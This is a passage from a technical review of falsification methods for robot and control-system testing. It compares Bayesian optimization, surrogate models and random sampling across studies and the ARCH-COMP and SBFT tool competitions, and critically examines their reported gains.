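*Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared a Gaussian process with random sampling on much rarer events. It tested a world model instead of a policy. Some robots use world models to predict the results of their actions, so a bad prediction can lead to a bad action.

The main experiment uses PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a goal. A scenario sets the horizontal and vertical positions of the robot, the block and the goal, and each of these six parameters can take five values. Removing combinations that place the block too close to the robot or the goal leaves 12,016 scenarios. For each query, Shi and colleagues simulate the chosen scenario with eight random seeds and average the four largest forecast errors to get a score. A forecast has no natural pass or fail, so they set thresholds on this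 score in advance.

The BASINLENS falsifier starts with three random queries, then draws candidates from two sources. The first is the 16 scenarios with the highest upper confidence bound under a GP, since the search is for large errors. The second is scenarios made by changing one coordinate of one of the four worst scenarios so far. A scenario has at most 24 such neighbours, since each of its six coordinates has four other values. BASINLENS ranks all the candidates by the GP's score and raises the ranking of those that are near bad scenarios or unlike anything already run.

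The comparison includes random sampling and GP-UCB, which uses the GP without the one-coordinate changes. Each method had 64 searches of 64 queries. A search scores a hit if it finds at least one scenario above the threshold. We can estimate the base rate of such scenarios from random sampling's hit rate, and then calculate how many random queries would match GP-UCB:

| Threshold | Estimated base rate | Hit rate, random sampling | Hit rate, GP-UCB | Hit rate, BASINLENS | Random queries needed to match GP-UCB |
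|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 0.7% | 35.9% | 62.5% | 71.9% | 141 |
| 1.60 | 0.18% | 10.9% | 40.6% | 54.7% | 288 |
| 1.62 | 0.13% | 7.8% | 28.1% | 32.8% | 260 |

This comparison is close to the case that the driving studies leave out, with six parameters, a base rate below 1% and equal budgets. GP-UCB clearly helps here. At the 1.60 threshold, its 64 queries match 288 random ones, a 4.5-fold gain. Only seven of the 64 random searches succeeded, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 11. At the 1.55 threshold, where qualifying scenarios are about four times as common, the gain is 2.2.

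BASINLENS's lead over GP-UCB is less certain. At the 1.60 threshold, its hit rate was slightly lower than GP-UCB's after 16 and 32 queries and higher only after 64, where the difference had $p = 0.061$. Its average worst score after 64 queries was also higher, 1.572 against 1.547, and that difference had stronger statistical support.

The same searches look less impressive when scored by the number of queries needed to get the first hit. If an unsuccessful search counts as 65 queries, the averages at the 1.60 threshold are 61.3 for random sampling, 51.7 for GP-UCB and 49.7 for BASINLENS. Most of the random searches and more than half of the GP-UCB searches never succeeded, so the assigned value of 65 largely determines the averages.

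Two features of the experiment suit a GP. The falsifier chooses from a fixed list, so it can find the best candidate by scoring them all instead of solving a separate optimization problem. The forecast error also seems to change gradually between neighbouring scenarios. On another PushT grid, Shi and colleagues started from the eight worst scenarios BASINLENS had found and moved one coordinate at a time to an adjacent value. With fresh seeds, these scenarios and their neighbours had an average error of 1.25, compared with 0.55 around randomly chosen scenarios.

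Adaptive search may have less of an advantage when the selected scenarios are retested on new seeds. All methods score scenarios on the same eight seeds, so a scenario can look bad because of those seeds alone. On a smaller grid of 576 scenarios, Shi and colleagues reran the selected ones with 16 new seeds. The average error was 1.292 for random sampling's selections, 1.278 for GP-UCB's and 1.311 for BASINLENS's, compared with 1.186 for the default starting position. They caution against treating this as a direct comparison, because each method contributed a different number of scenarios. Still, GP-UCB's selections had a slightly lower average error than random sampling's, so these figures are no evidence that its advantage carried over to new seeds.

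### Where the surrogate lost its lead

On a grid of 431 PushT scenarios, random sampling had the highest hit rate of the standard methods after 32 queries. A hit here means finding one of the worst 5% of scenarios, and each method had 512 searches:

| Method | 8 queries | 16 queries | 32 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 36.1% | 56.2% | 82.8% |
| GP-UCB | 47.5% | 68.9% | 80.1% |
| Cross-entropy method | 32.6% | 57.2% | 81.1% |
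| BASINLENS | 45.5% | 67.2% | 80.3% |
| BASINLENS variant with pairwise terms | 51.2% | 86.9% | 96.1% |

Random sampling's lead over GP-UCB at 32 queries is small enough to be chance. GP-UCB's loss of its earlier 13-point lead is more informative. About 31% of GP-UCB searches were still unsuccessful after 16 queries, and only 36% of those succeeded in the next 16, compared with 61% of random sampling's unsuccessful searches. GP-UCB probably kept testing near the best scenario it had found, even when that region contained none of the worst 5%. Switching from GP-UCB to random sampling after 16 queries would have given a hit rate of about 88%, higher than either method alone.

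The variant in the last row replaces the GP with a regression on the coordinates, their squares and their pairwise products. A product can represent an effect that depends on two coordinates together, such as the robot's position relative to the block. This variant reached 86.9% after 16 queries, more than the GP reached after 32. With so few results, a simple surrogate that includes the right interactions can learn faster than a flexible one that has to infer them from the data.

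A surrogate can also be worse than random sampling from the start. Shi and colleagues searched for forecast errors in PointMaze, a navigation task with 480 scenarios, using the same kind of upper-confidence rule with a simpler surrogate that averages nearby results. After 32 queries, 0.8% of these searches had found one of the five worst scenarios, compared with 29.7% of random searches.

The way this surrogate encodes the random seed probably explains much of the result. The seed, a scenario parameter numbered 0 to 11, sets the starting state. The surrogate receives it divided by 64, so all 12 seeds lie within 0.17 of each other, while the surrogate's length scale is 0.55. It therefore treats the seeds as nearly interchangeable, although consecutive seeds can give completely different starting states. If some seeds cause much larger errors than others, the surrogate can hardly learn which.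 A search that kept the seed of a bad scenario and changed only the robot's actions did better than random sampling at 4, 16 and 32 queries, and about equally well at 8. For a parameter without a meaningful order, a tester should use a surrogate that treats each value as a separate category.

Forecast errors also differ from policy failures. Shi and colleagues compared a planner that ranks actions by the world model's forecasts with one that ranks them by the simulator's true outcomes. Relying on the forecasts reduced progress towards the goal by 0.44 of the starting distance in four scenarios with large forecast errors, and by 0.47 in four with medium errors. Finding the worst forecasts therefore didn't identify the situations in which planning suffered most, although four scenarios per group is a small sample. The experiment is better evidence about search methods than about robot failures.

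### Varied failures with a human partner

Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, wanted a varied set of difficult scenarios instead of the single worst one. They tested a robot arm that works with a simulated person. In the teleoperation task, the person steers the arm with a joystick while the robot guesses which of two objects the person wants and helps to reach it. Each scenario is defined by four coordinates for the objects and five numbers that specify disturbances to the person's path, for nine parameters in total. In the collaboration task, the person labels three packages while the robot stamps them, and the six parameters are the packages' coordinates.

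The tester picks two features in which the scenarios should differ, such as the distance between the objects and the amount of noise in the person's input. A grid divides all combinations of these features into cells. Each cell keeps the scenario in which the team took longest to finish, and a method's score is the sum of those times. A method can raise its score by filling empty cells or by finding slower scenarios for filled ones.

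The surrogate is a neural network that first predicts which parts of the workspace the robot and the person will pass through, and then the completion time and the two features. An evolutionary search fills a grid with scenarios using only these predictions. The falsifier simulates some of these scenarios, retrains the network and repeats. One version of the search also uses the network's gradients.

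Each method ran 10,000 simulations. The table shows each method's score divided by random sampling's. The collaboration task appears with two different pairs of features, and once with two extra parameters for the person's speed and rationality. MAP-Elites is an evolutionary method that mutates the scenarios already in the grid. CMA-MAE combines such a grid with the adaptive sampling of CMA-ES.

| Task | Parameters | MAP-Elites | CMA-MAE | Surrogate | Surrogate with gradients |
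|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 9 | 1.22 | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.22 |
| Collaboration, object distance and wrong guesses | 6 | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Collaboration, robot path and waiting time | 6 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Collaboration with human parameters | 8 | 1.24 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.63 |

The surrogate methods clearly beat random sampling in every row, but there are better alternatives to them than random sampling. CMA-MAE, which has no surrogate, achieved about 70% of their gain over random sampling on teleoperation and half of it in the first collaboration test. It did as well as the better surrogate method when the person's speed and rationality varied. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that these two parameters change the person's path much more than object positions do, which makes the outcome harder to predict. In the test with robot path and waiting time, MAP-Elites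 was not significantly worse than either surrogate method.

The teleoperation score also has a maximum of 25,000, because the grid has 2,500 cells and a scenario lasts at most 10 seconds. Random sampling scored 9,647, so no method can score more than about 2.6 times as high. The best surrogate method reached 86% of the maximum, and some of the remaining cells may be impossible to fill.

The surrogate network placed only 2–4% of scenarios in exactly the right cell and missed by 6 to 11 cells on average, but the proposals were still varied enough to fill many different cells when simulated. The network was much less reliable when the search placed objects outside the workspace, which a repair step moved back to valid positions before simulation. Without a penalty for large repairs, the search exploited absurd predictions for these invalid inputs, and none of the surrogate runs finished.

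The surrogate methods saved time only when the simulations were slow. In the collaboration task, where each scenario takes a couple of minutes to simulate, they reached a given score sooner. In the teleoperation task, where each scenario takes a few seconds, they needed fewer simulations to reach the same score but took longer overall, because training the network and searching its predictions took hours.

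Bhatt and colleagues also reproduced four of the scenarios with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated movements. In one, the robot headed for a package, realized too late that the person was going to the same one, and had to move all the way back to another. These reproductions show that the scenarios aren't only simulation artefacts, but not how often they would occur, since the person followed a script. The search found bugs in the simulation too, including positions that the real arm could reach but the simulated one couldn't.

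### Mapping where an arm fails

Innes and Ramamoorthy used a GP to learn how the safety margin varies over the whole scenario space. After each test, their method runs the candidate $x$ with the highest value of

$$\alpha\, e^2(x) + (1 - \alpha)\,\sigma^2(x)$$

Here $\sigma(x)$ is the GP's uncertainty. To get $e(x)$, the method takes the tested scenario nearest to $x$, refits the GP without it, and measures the refitted GP's error on that scenario. The weight $\alpha$ rises when the GP's prediction for the latest result was further off than these errors suggested it would be. For example, say one candidate has $e = 0.20$ and $\sigma = 0.10$, and another has $e = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.20$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the scores are 0.034 and 0.010, so the method runs the first, which is near a place where the GP has predicted badly. With $\alpha = 0.2$, they are 0.016 and 0.033, so it runs the second,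 where it has little data. The choice does not depend on whether the predicted margin is negative.

The experiments compared this GP design with random tests and with a uniform design, which spreads a fixed number of tests evenly. All three tasks use a simulated arm. In the reaching task, the gripper must come within 5 cm of a cube in one second, and the two parameters are the cube's coordinates on the table. In the pick-and-place task, the arm must carry a cube to another container without dropping it, and the only parameter is the cube's mass, from 20 to 70 grams. In the sliding task, a policy trained by reinforcement learning knocks a puck to a target whose two coordinates vary. The table is more slippery than the one the policy was trained on.

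The score is the error of the predicted margin. Random tests gave the worst maps in all three tasks. This fits the theory, since even coverage works best with one or two parameters. The GP design's advantage over the uniform design was smaller and depended on the task:

- On the reaching task, there was little difference at 10 to 30 tests. The GP design was better at most larger budgets.
- On the pick-and-place task, the two were about equal throughout.
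- On the sliding task, the GP design needed 50 to 60 tests to catch up with the uniform design and was better after that.

Innes and Ramamoorthy attribute the early tie on the reaching task to a lack of data, but the set-up could also explain it. Their GP design starts with 50 evenly spread tests, apparently on top of the stated budget. If the other designs received the same 50, then at a stated budget of 10 the methods share 50 of their 60 tests and can hardly differ. If they didn't, the GP design had 60 tests when the others had 10, and a tie would be a poor result for it.

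The pick-and-place result shows that a GP models sudden jumps poorly. The arm easily handles cubes of up to about 35 grams and can't lift those above 60. In between, the margin jumps repeatedly because the cube slips from the gripper at different points along its path. The GP assumes that the margin varies equally fast everywhere, which is false here. Bayesian optimization also had little room to improve the search, because 50 evenly spread tests already include one at about every gram.

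On the reaching task, the uniform design's error rose and fell as the number of tests increased. Adding one test can shift the whole pattern of test points, so whether a test lands in a small failure region is partly luck. After 50 tests, the GP design's map showed both the unreachable edges of the table and a small dead zone near the robot's base. The maps from the other two designs didn't yet show this shape.

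The sliding map revealed a weakness that the researchers hadn't expected. The policy usually overshot on the slippery table but could often nudge the puck back. When the target was far away and almost straight ahead of the puck, the arm couldn't get behind the puck quickly enough to do this. A search that stopped at its first failure might have found only the more obvious problem, that the puck falls off the far side of the table. The study is good evidence that adaptive tests improve a map with two parameters. It provides little evidence about how many tests are needed to find a failure, because at least a fifth of the mass range fails on the pick-and-place task, so random sampling would need about five tests at most.

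*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) makes a stronger claim for adaptive mapping, but on weaker evidence. Kim, who works for the Seoul company AgentAI, presents the tool as a check for robot policies before they enter a factory. The main experiment tests a scripted pick-and-place controller on a simulated Franka Panda arm. Each scenario has eight parameters, including the object's mass, size and friction and the number of obstacles.

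The method has two stages. It first runs 10,000 Latin hypercube samples. It then divides the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and keeps the part of the range where the controller succeeds 30–70% of the time. A further 10,000 samples come from the resulting box. The paper describes this as adaptive failure discovery, but the second stage found far fewer failures than the first:

| Stage | Simulations | Failures | Failure rate |
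|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10,000 | 6,668 | 66.7% |
| Boundary | 10,000 | 3,615 | 36.2% |

A drop in the failure rate is reasonable if the aim is to map the boundary between success and failure, because the second stage avoids regions where the controller nearly always fails. But the experiment then can't support a claim that the method finds failures more efficiently. The second stage wasn't especially good at reaching the boundary either. The paper reports 31.1% coverage of the transition zone, below its estimate of about 40% for uniform sampling in the narrowed ranges. One likely reason is that the method evaluates each parameter separately. A moderate mass may give a 50% success rate on average even though, at any given friction, the controller almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

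Kim measures the benefit with a logistic regression that predicts failure from the parameters. The model is scored by AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. The AUC is 0.754 for the uniform stage alone and 0.780 for both stages combined. However, a high AUC is easier to reach on the combined data, because the uniform scenarios fail nearly twice as often as the boundary ones. Predicting failure from the stage alone would give an AUC of about 0.65 on the combined data, compared with 0.50 within either stage. The rise of 0.026 may therefore come from the mix of scenarios rather than from a better map of the failures. Scoring both models on the same separate set of scenarios would show whether it does.

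Another section of the paper is presented as a comparison with random search and Bayesian optimization at a fixed budget of 20,000 simulations, but it includes no Bayesian optimization run. The figure for uniform sampling, 0.754, is the same as the one for the first stage's 10,000 simulations, so the budgets were probably not equal. The figure for sampling only near the boundary, 0.760, is an estimate.

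There is an arithmetic problem as well. Kim gives a formula for the friction $\mu$ at which the controller succeeds half the time with an object of mass $m$ in kilograms:

$$\mu = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}$$

For a 1 kg object, the formula gives 0.82, but the text states 0.62. A factory that used the value in the text would accept objects that are well inside the failure region according to the formula.

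Kim also ran seven vision-language-action models on 68 fixed scenarios, and every model failed all of them. One was a version of GR00T-N1.6 that had succeeded in 97.65% of tests in another simulator. Kanwal and colleagues found that GR00T-N1.6 succeeded in 64% of random scenes. The base failure rate therefore depends heavily on the simulator and on how the tester connects the model to it. Kim rules out a fault in the set-up because the scripted controller passed all 68 scenarios, but that controller presumably doesn't depend on the camera images or on the conversion of the models' outputs into arm movements. When a model fails every scenario, a falsifier can't find failures at a higher rate than random sampling does, so its gain is at most 1.

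## Shared benchmarks and tool competitions

A shared benchmark gives every falsifier the same simulated systems, requirements and simulation budget, which removes differences like those between Kim's tests and the tests by Kanwal and colleagues. It also prevents developers from choosing only the problems that suit their method. They can still tune their tools to the benchmark, and the rules may let them choose some scenario parameters.

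### The ARCH-COMP contest

ARCH-COMP has published falsification results since 2017. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, which had eight tools. The benchmark systems include a car's automatic transmission, five cars following one another, an engine's fuel control, a levitating magnet, an F-16's ground-avoidance system and a pacemaker.

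The requirements are formulas in temporal logic. The simplest one for the transmission is

$$\square_{[0,20]}\,(v < 120)$$

which means that the speed $v$ stays below 120 at every moment of the first 20 seconds. A harder one concerns the gap between the last two of the five cars:

$$\square_{[0,65]}\,\Diamond_{[0,30]}\,\square_{[0,5]}\,(y_5 - y_4 \ge 8)$$

At every moment of the first 65 seconds, a five-second period in which the gap stays at 8 or more must begin within the next 30 seconds. To break this requirement, the falsifier has to repeatedly make the gap drop below 8 over half a minute.

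The falsifier controls signals that change over time, such as throttle and brake. It describes each signal by its values at a few control points, and these values are the scenario parameters. Developers choose the control points in one version of the contest, while the organisers fix the format in the other. For the five cars, throttle and brake each take 20 values, one every five seconds, so the search has 40 parameters.

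Each tool searches for a failure of each requirement ten times, with up to 1,500 simulations per search. The teams run their tools on their own computers and submit the failing inputs. Khandait then replays the inputs and checks that they are within the allowed ranges, that they break the requirement and that the reported margin is consistent with this. These checks found that some failures reported by FalCAuN, a tool that learns a simplified state machine of the system, weren't failures, because the tool ignores some of what happens between control points. The checks don't cover the number of simulations a team says it needed.

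### Results of the 2026 edition

The 2026 report includes uniform random sampling and two entries that use Gaussian processes, both from the same team. ConBO-LS runs BO on all of a system's requirements at once and drops each requirement after breaking it. Part-X divides the scenario space into regions and fits a separate Gaussian process in each. The team submitted no new results in 2026, so the organisers reprinted those from 2025.

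Three of the other tools use different approaches. FlexiFal uses a decision tree as its surrogate. ForeSee uses CMA-ES and a tree search that selects which part of the formula to try to falsify. CRLFal trains a neural network by reinforcement learning to choose the inputs step by step.

The table shows results for the fixed input format, ordered from easy to hard requirements. Each cell gives the number of successful searches out of ten, with the mean number of simulations in brackets.

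| Requirement | Random | ConBO-LS | Part-X | FlexiFal | ForeSee | CRLFal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed below 4,750 for 10 s | 10 (19) | 10 (14) | 10 (7) | 10 (64) | 7 (52) | 10 (21) |
| Gap between last two cars at most 40 | 10 (16) | 10 (18) | 10 (18) | 10 (192) | 10 (39) | 10 (5) |
| Speed below 50 for 8 s if engine speed stays below 3,000 | 10 (472) | 6 (782) | 10 (308) | 10 (265) | 10 (252) | 10 (53) |
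| All four gaps between cars above 7.5 | 6 (397) | 10 (244) | 10 (607) | 10 (1,100) | 10 (102) | 10 (40) |
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 5 (1,132) | 10 (31) | No result | 8 (473) | 10 (31) |
| Gap regularly returns to 8 or more | 0 | 1 (1,387) | 0 | No result | 8 (523) | 8 (44) |

The first two rows give almost no evidence about GPs. ConBO-LS starts with 100 simulations chosen without a surrogate, and Part-X starts with 20, so both usually found these failures before they used a GP. FlexiFal needed more simulations than random sampling, probably because it collects a data set before it starts to search.

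GPs make a clear difference in the fifth row. In 15,000 simulations, random sampling never made the car reach 120, so the base failure rate is probably below 0.02%. Part-X needed 31 simulations on average, only about ten more than its warm-up. If both methods used the same control points, this is at least a 160-fold gain. The task suits a GP very well because pressing the throttle harder steadily raises the speed, and the car is fastest with full throttle and no braking. Those settings are at the ends of the parameter ranges, where BO tends to sample anyway.

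A search may not need a surrogate to find this failure. GLLMPro, a tool that prompts the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs, broke the 120 limit with its first simulation in all ten searches. Its prompts keep signal names such as "throttle" and "brake", so general knowledge about cars is enough to find the failure. GLLMPro had less of an advantage on the requirement in the third row, where the car has to accelerate quickly while keeping its engine speed low. It found a violation in nine searches, after 317 simulations on average.

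ConBO-LS did worse than random sampling on that third requirement. It was still searching for violations of the 120 limit, which need full throttle, and this probably steered it away from the gentle driving that the third requirement needs. It did better than random sampling on the four gaps, with one failure per 244 simulations. Random sampling found six failures in about 8,400 simulations, or one per 1,400, but six are too few to estimate the gain precisely.

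The means for ConBO-LS are also calculated differently from the others. In the last row, ConBO-LS succeeded in one search, with a mean of 1,387 simulations and a median of 1,500. The two would be equal if only that search counted. The figures fit if the nine unsuccessful searches count as 1,500 each and the successful one took 373. The figures for random sampling leave out unsuccessful searches.

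ConBO-LS also must split one budget of 1,500 simulations among all of a system's requirements, while the other tools get 1,500 for each requirement. This puts it at a disadvantage against the other adaptive tools but not against random sampling, because a tester can check the same random simulations against every requirement.

Part-X also estimates the base failure rate. For the third requirement, its 95% confidence interval is 3.4% to 19.7%. Random sampling took 472 simulations on average to find a failure, which suggests a rate of about 0.2%. Even at a rate of 3.4%, it would need only about 29. At least one of the two estimates must be wrong, unless the methods used different control points. Khandait and colleagues report the intervals but don't analyse them.

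FReaK, the strongest surrogate in recent editions, fits a linear model to the system's dynamics. It didn't take part in 2026, but *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives its results for the previous year. On the third requirement it needed 17 simulations, while random sampling needed 27 times as many. It also found a violation of the last requirement in all ten searches, using 1,350 simulations on average.

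The organisers didn't name a winner, partly because some tools need tuning for each experiment. For example, FlexiFal's developers chose the size of its data set by trial and error. The developers of another tool, ATheNA, studied each system and wrote an extra score that guides the search towards likely failures. The simulation counts don't include this work.

### Which kind of BO finds rare failures

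Ramezani and colleagues tested BO more thoroughly on problems from the 2019 contest and a few others. They compared standard BO, the trust-region method TuRBO with four acquisition functions, and πBO, which uses the tester's prior beliefs. They ran each method 20 times per problem, with 1,000 simulations per run. For πBO's prior, they divided each parameter's range into quarters and weighted the two outer quarters 0.4 each and the two inner quarters 0.1 each.

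Two methods without a surrogate served as baselines. One alternates between corners of the scenario space, where every parameter is at an end of its range, and uniformly random scenarios. The other, line search, draws random lines through the space and searches along them for low margins. The lines can extend beyond the allowed ranges, so this method often tests extreme values.

Ramezani and colleagues separated problems that the corner-and-random method solves easily from problems that it mostly fails to solve. Averaging the hit rates in each group gives:

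| Method | 13 easier problems | 11 hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Corners and random tests | 100% | 9% |
| Standard BO | 97% | 16% |
| πBO, prior for extreme values | 93% | 40% |
| Line search | 91% | 65% |
| TuRBO, lower confidence bound | 79% | 80% |
| TuRBO, probability of a margin below −1 | 77% | 75% |
| TuRBO, Thompson sampling | 76% | 76% |
| TuRBO, probability of a margin below 0 | 72% | 70% |

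Ramezani and colleagues chose the hard problems because the corner-and-random method does badly on them, so its poor results there are expected. They didn't use standard BO's results to choose the problems, but those results also fell from 97% to 16%. Standard BO spent most of its simulations at the edges of the space, so it found the same kinds of failure as a search of the corners and missed the others.

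The results for individual hard problems show where the local surrogate helped. In these results, TuRBO uses the lower confidence bound, and the numbers in brackets are again the mean number of simulations over successful searches.

| Problem | Parameters | Standard BO | πBO | TuRBO | Line search | Corners and random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 50 for 8 s if engine speed stays below 3,000 | 40 | 0% | 0% | 100% (300) | 100% (127) | 0% |
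| Speed at most 85 for 10 s unless engine speed reaches 4,500 | 10 | 0% | 90% (293) | 100% (161) | 30% (543) | 0% |
| A set sequence of gears never occurs | 10 | 0% | 35% (525) | 25% (507) | 25% (568) | 30% (621) |
| Gap between cars regularly returns to 8 or more | 8 | 0% | 30% (629) | 80% (348) | 40% (381) | 0% |
| The same | 40 | 0% | 0% | 95% (717) | 10% (620) | 0% |
| Magnet settles near its target | 3 | 35% (230) | 25% (299) | 15% (570) | 45% (400) | 0% |
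| F-16 avoids the ground | 3 | 25% (685) | 60% (350) | 70% (303) | 65% (530) | 5% (767) |

Uniform random sampling isn't among the methods, but half of the corner-and-random tests are uniformly random. On the 40-parameter gap problem, about 10,000 of these uniformly random tests found no failure, so the base failure rate is probably below 0.03%. Below that rate, random sampling with 1,000 simulations would find a failure in at most about a quarter of searches, while TuRBO found one in 19 of 20. This is strong evidence that a GP can beat random sampling with 40 parameters if it models only part of the space.

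A surrogate isn't always the best choice. On the engine-speed problem in the first row, line search and TuRBO both always succeeded, but line search needed fewer than half as many simulations. The study dates from 2022, before Hvarfner and colleagues proposed length scales that grow with the number of parameters, so standard BO might do better today.

In the gear problem, a simulation either produces the required sequence or doesn't, so the margin has only two values and contains no useful information. The corner-and-random method succeeded in 30% of searches, each of which included about 500 random tests. If all 1,000 tests in each search had been random, about 50% of searches would have succeeded, slightly more than with any method in the study.

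Margins can also be flat in a more ordinary driving problem. Ramezani (2022), in *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulates a car with adaptive cruise control following another car. The margin is the smallest amount by which the distance between them exceeds the safe distance. If the car in front keeps accelerating, the two cars are closest to the limit at the start, before the chosen accelerations take effect, so the margin is identical across a region of scenarios.

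The πBO results show that a prior's value depends heavily on the number of parameters. The prior favours extreme values, which are the wrong place to look on many of the hard problems. πBO usually recovered from this with 10 parameters but almost never with 40. If the weights multiply across parameters, a corner of a 40-parameter space starts with $4^{40}$, or about $10^{24}$, times the weight of the centre.

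Ramezani and colleagues recommend the lower confidence bound as the acquisition function for TuRBO. Its lead depends on the 40-parameter gap problem alone, where it succeeded in 95% of searches and the other three acquisition functions succeeded in 0–60%. On the remaining ten hard problems, all four had average success rates between 76% and 79%. The choice of acquisition function therefore seems to matter much less than the choice between a local and a global surrogate.

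### When the same benchmark isn't the same problem

Both studies include the engine-speed requirement, but it was much easier to violate in ARCH-COMP. Random sampling found a violation there in every search, after 472 simulations on average. At that rate, the roughly 10,000 random tests in the study by Ramezani and colleagues should have produced about 21 failures, but they produced none.

The number of control points probably explains this. ARCH-COMP's fixed format lets throttle and brake change every five seconds over 33 seconds, which takes about 14 parameters, while Ramezani and colleagues list 40. Engine speed stays low for 30 seconds only if every throttle value is moderate, which is much less likely with 20 random values than with seven. How a tester divides a signal into parameters can therefore change the base failure rate more than tenfold, even for the same system and requirement.

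One of the five-car requirements has 40 parameters in both studies, and ARCH-COMP's random sampling found a violation after 12 simulations on average. TuRBO begins with 80 uniformly random simulations on this problem, so it should nearly always find a failure before it fits a GP. Instead, its four versions took 104 to 242 simulations on average, and one version found no failure in five of 20 searches. The published set-ups don't explain this discrepancy, and TuRBO's weak results on the easier problems may partly come from a fault in the experiment. This doubt doesn't apply to its successes on the hard problems, because random tests found almost no failures there.

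### The lane-keeping competition

The SBFT workshop on software testing has run a contest that is closer to robot policies. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2023 edition, in which six tools generated roads meant to make a simulated car leave its lane. Each road is a list of points on a map joined by a smooth curve, which must not cross itself or turn too sharply.

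The tools tested two driving policies. BeamNG.AI is given the whole road in advance and plans its path. Dave-2 is a neural network trained to imitate another driver, and it steers from camera images. Each tool ran six searches on BeamNG.AI and five on Dave-2, with three hours for each search.

The score rewards variety in the failures a tool finds. The organisers describe each failure by four features: how many directions the road covers, how sharp its tightest curve is, how much the steering angle varies and how close the car drives to the edge of the lane. They divide each feature into ten intervals, giving a map of 10,000 cells. For each of the two policies, a tool's score is the number of cells it reached divided by the number that at least one tool reached. Its final score is the sum of the two.

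| Tool | Valid roads, BeamNG.AI | Failures | Valid roads, Dave-2 | Failures | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 266 | 43.3 | 129 | 6.0 | 0.222 |
| RIGAA | 305 | 30.3 | 178 | 4.2 | 0.151 |
| WOGAN | 399 | 22.8 | 278 | 0.4 | 0.070 |

CRAG, the winner, doesn't use a surrogate. It describes a road by the length and curvature of its segments and chooses the values by combinatorial testing, which covers the combinations of a few parameters at a time instead of all parameters at once. For example, five parameters with four values each have 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen roads cover every pair of values for any two parameters.

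RIGAA uses an agent trained with reinforcement learning to build some of the roads in the first generation, then mutates and combines roads through evolutionary search. The search therefore starts from more promising roads than a random population would contain.

WOGAN trains a Wasserstein generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks, to generate roads resembling those that have brought the car closest to failure so far. A third network, the surrogate, predicts how badly the car will do on each new road, and WOGAN simulates the road with the worst prediction. It repeats this process after every test, so the generated roads should become steadily harder.

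WOGAN tested the most roads but found fewer failures than CRAG or RIGAA. About 16% of CRAG's valid roads made BeamNG.AI fail, compared with 10% for RIGAA and 6% for WOGAN. Almost half of WOGAN's roads were invalid, whereas CRAG describes roads by length and curvature, which makes it easy to produce valid roads with sharp bends. CRAG's advantage may therefore come as much from how it describes roads as from how it searches, and the contest results can't separate the two effects.

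The report attributes WOGAN's third place to its performance on Dave-2, but WOGAN found only 0.4 failures per search there. The report probably swapped the two policies' scores, which doesn't affect the final ranking.

Later self-driving contests set a different task. In the 2026 edition, tools prioritised existing tests instead of generating new ones (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026, *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*). Only one tool entered, and the organisers compared it with random ordering.

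### The drone competition

*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) introduced the drone contest, which still asks tools to generate tests. The tools place box-shaped obstacles in a 70-by-40-metre area, and a test counts as critical if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. The drone runs PX4-Avoidance, which detects obstacles with a camera and plans a path around them.

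A random generator won both 2025 editions overall, at SBFT and at the ICST conference. The ICST entrants also included an evolutionary tool, described in *Evolv-1 at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (Lechthaler, Prandi and colleagues, 2025), and a reinforcement-learning tool, described in *TGen-UQ at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (2025).

Shrinah and Eder (2025) explain in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* that they used their knowledge of the drone's planner to restrict the winning generator's random choices, so it doesn't sample uniformly. The first obstacle is a wall across the drone's path, with a third of its length on one side and two thirds on the other. The planner favours paths that point towards the goal, so the drone follows the shorter part. A second, longer wall, close behind the first and at a right angle to it, forces the drone through a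 tight S-shaped turn. The generator randomly varies the size, angle and position of the walls within these limits.

A fast simulator then screens each candidate test. It runs the drone's real planner but replaces the flight physics with simple rules, such as a top speed of 3 metres per second, which makes it about ten times faster than the full simulator. Only tests that bring the drone within 1.5 metres of a wall in the fast simulator are run in the full one. The fast simulator serves as a surrogate but needs no training data, because its developers could copy the planner.

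The contest ran at both venues again in 2026. That November, *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, by Shrinah, Eder and a colleague, compared a neural surrogate with the entrants from all three years and found it competitive. The network learns from 2,716 random tests to predict the smallest distance between drone and obstacle, then picks promising tests from large random batches. On average, 42% of the tests it picked were critical, compared with about 10% for the random generator alone.

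This is a gain of 4.2, out of a maximum of 10. If the training simulations count towards the budget, the surrogate finds more critical tests than the random generator only after about 850 further simulations. The paper also found that the network's predictions generalize less well to missions with a different kind of flight path.

### Resemblance to learned robot policies

Most ARCH-COMP systems are conventional controllers with one or two input signals and no camera. The falsifier often operates the machine itself, for instance by pressing the throttle, while a robot tester usually changes the surroundings. The success of corner searches may not carry over to robot policies, because extreme inputs are a more obvious way to break a speed limit than to make a robot arm drop a cup.

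A few of the systems have neural controllers, including one that regulates a steam condenser. In 2025, FReaK found a violation of the condenser's requirement in all ten searches, using 45 simulations on average, while the other tools that tried did not find any. None of the methods that Ramezani and colleagues tested found one either. The condenser has a single input signal and measurable physical states, so its dynamics are much easier to model than those of a robot with a camera.

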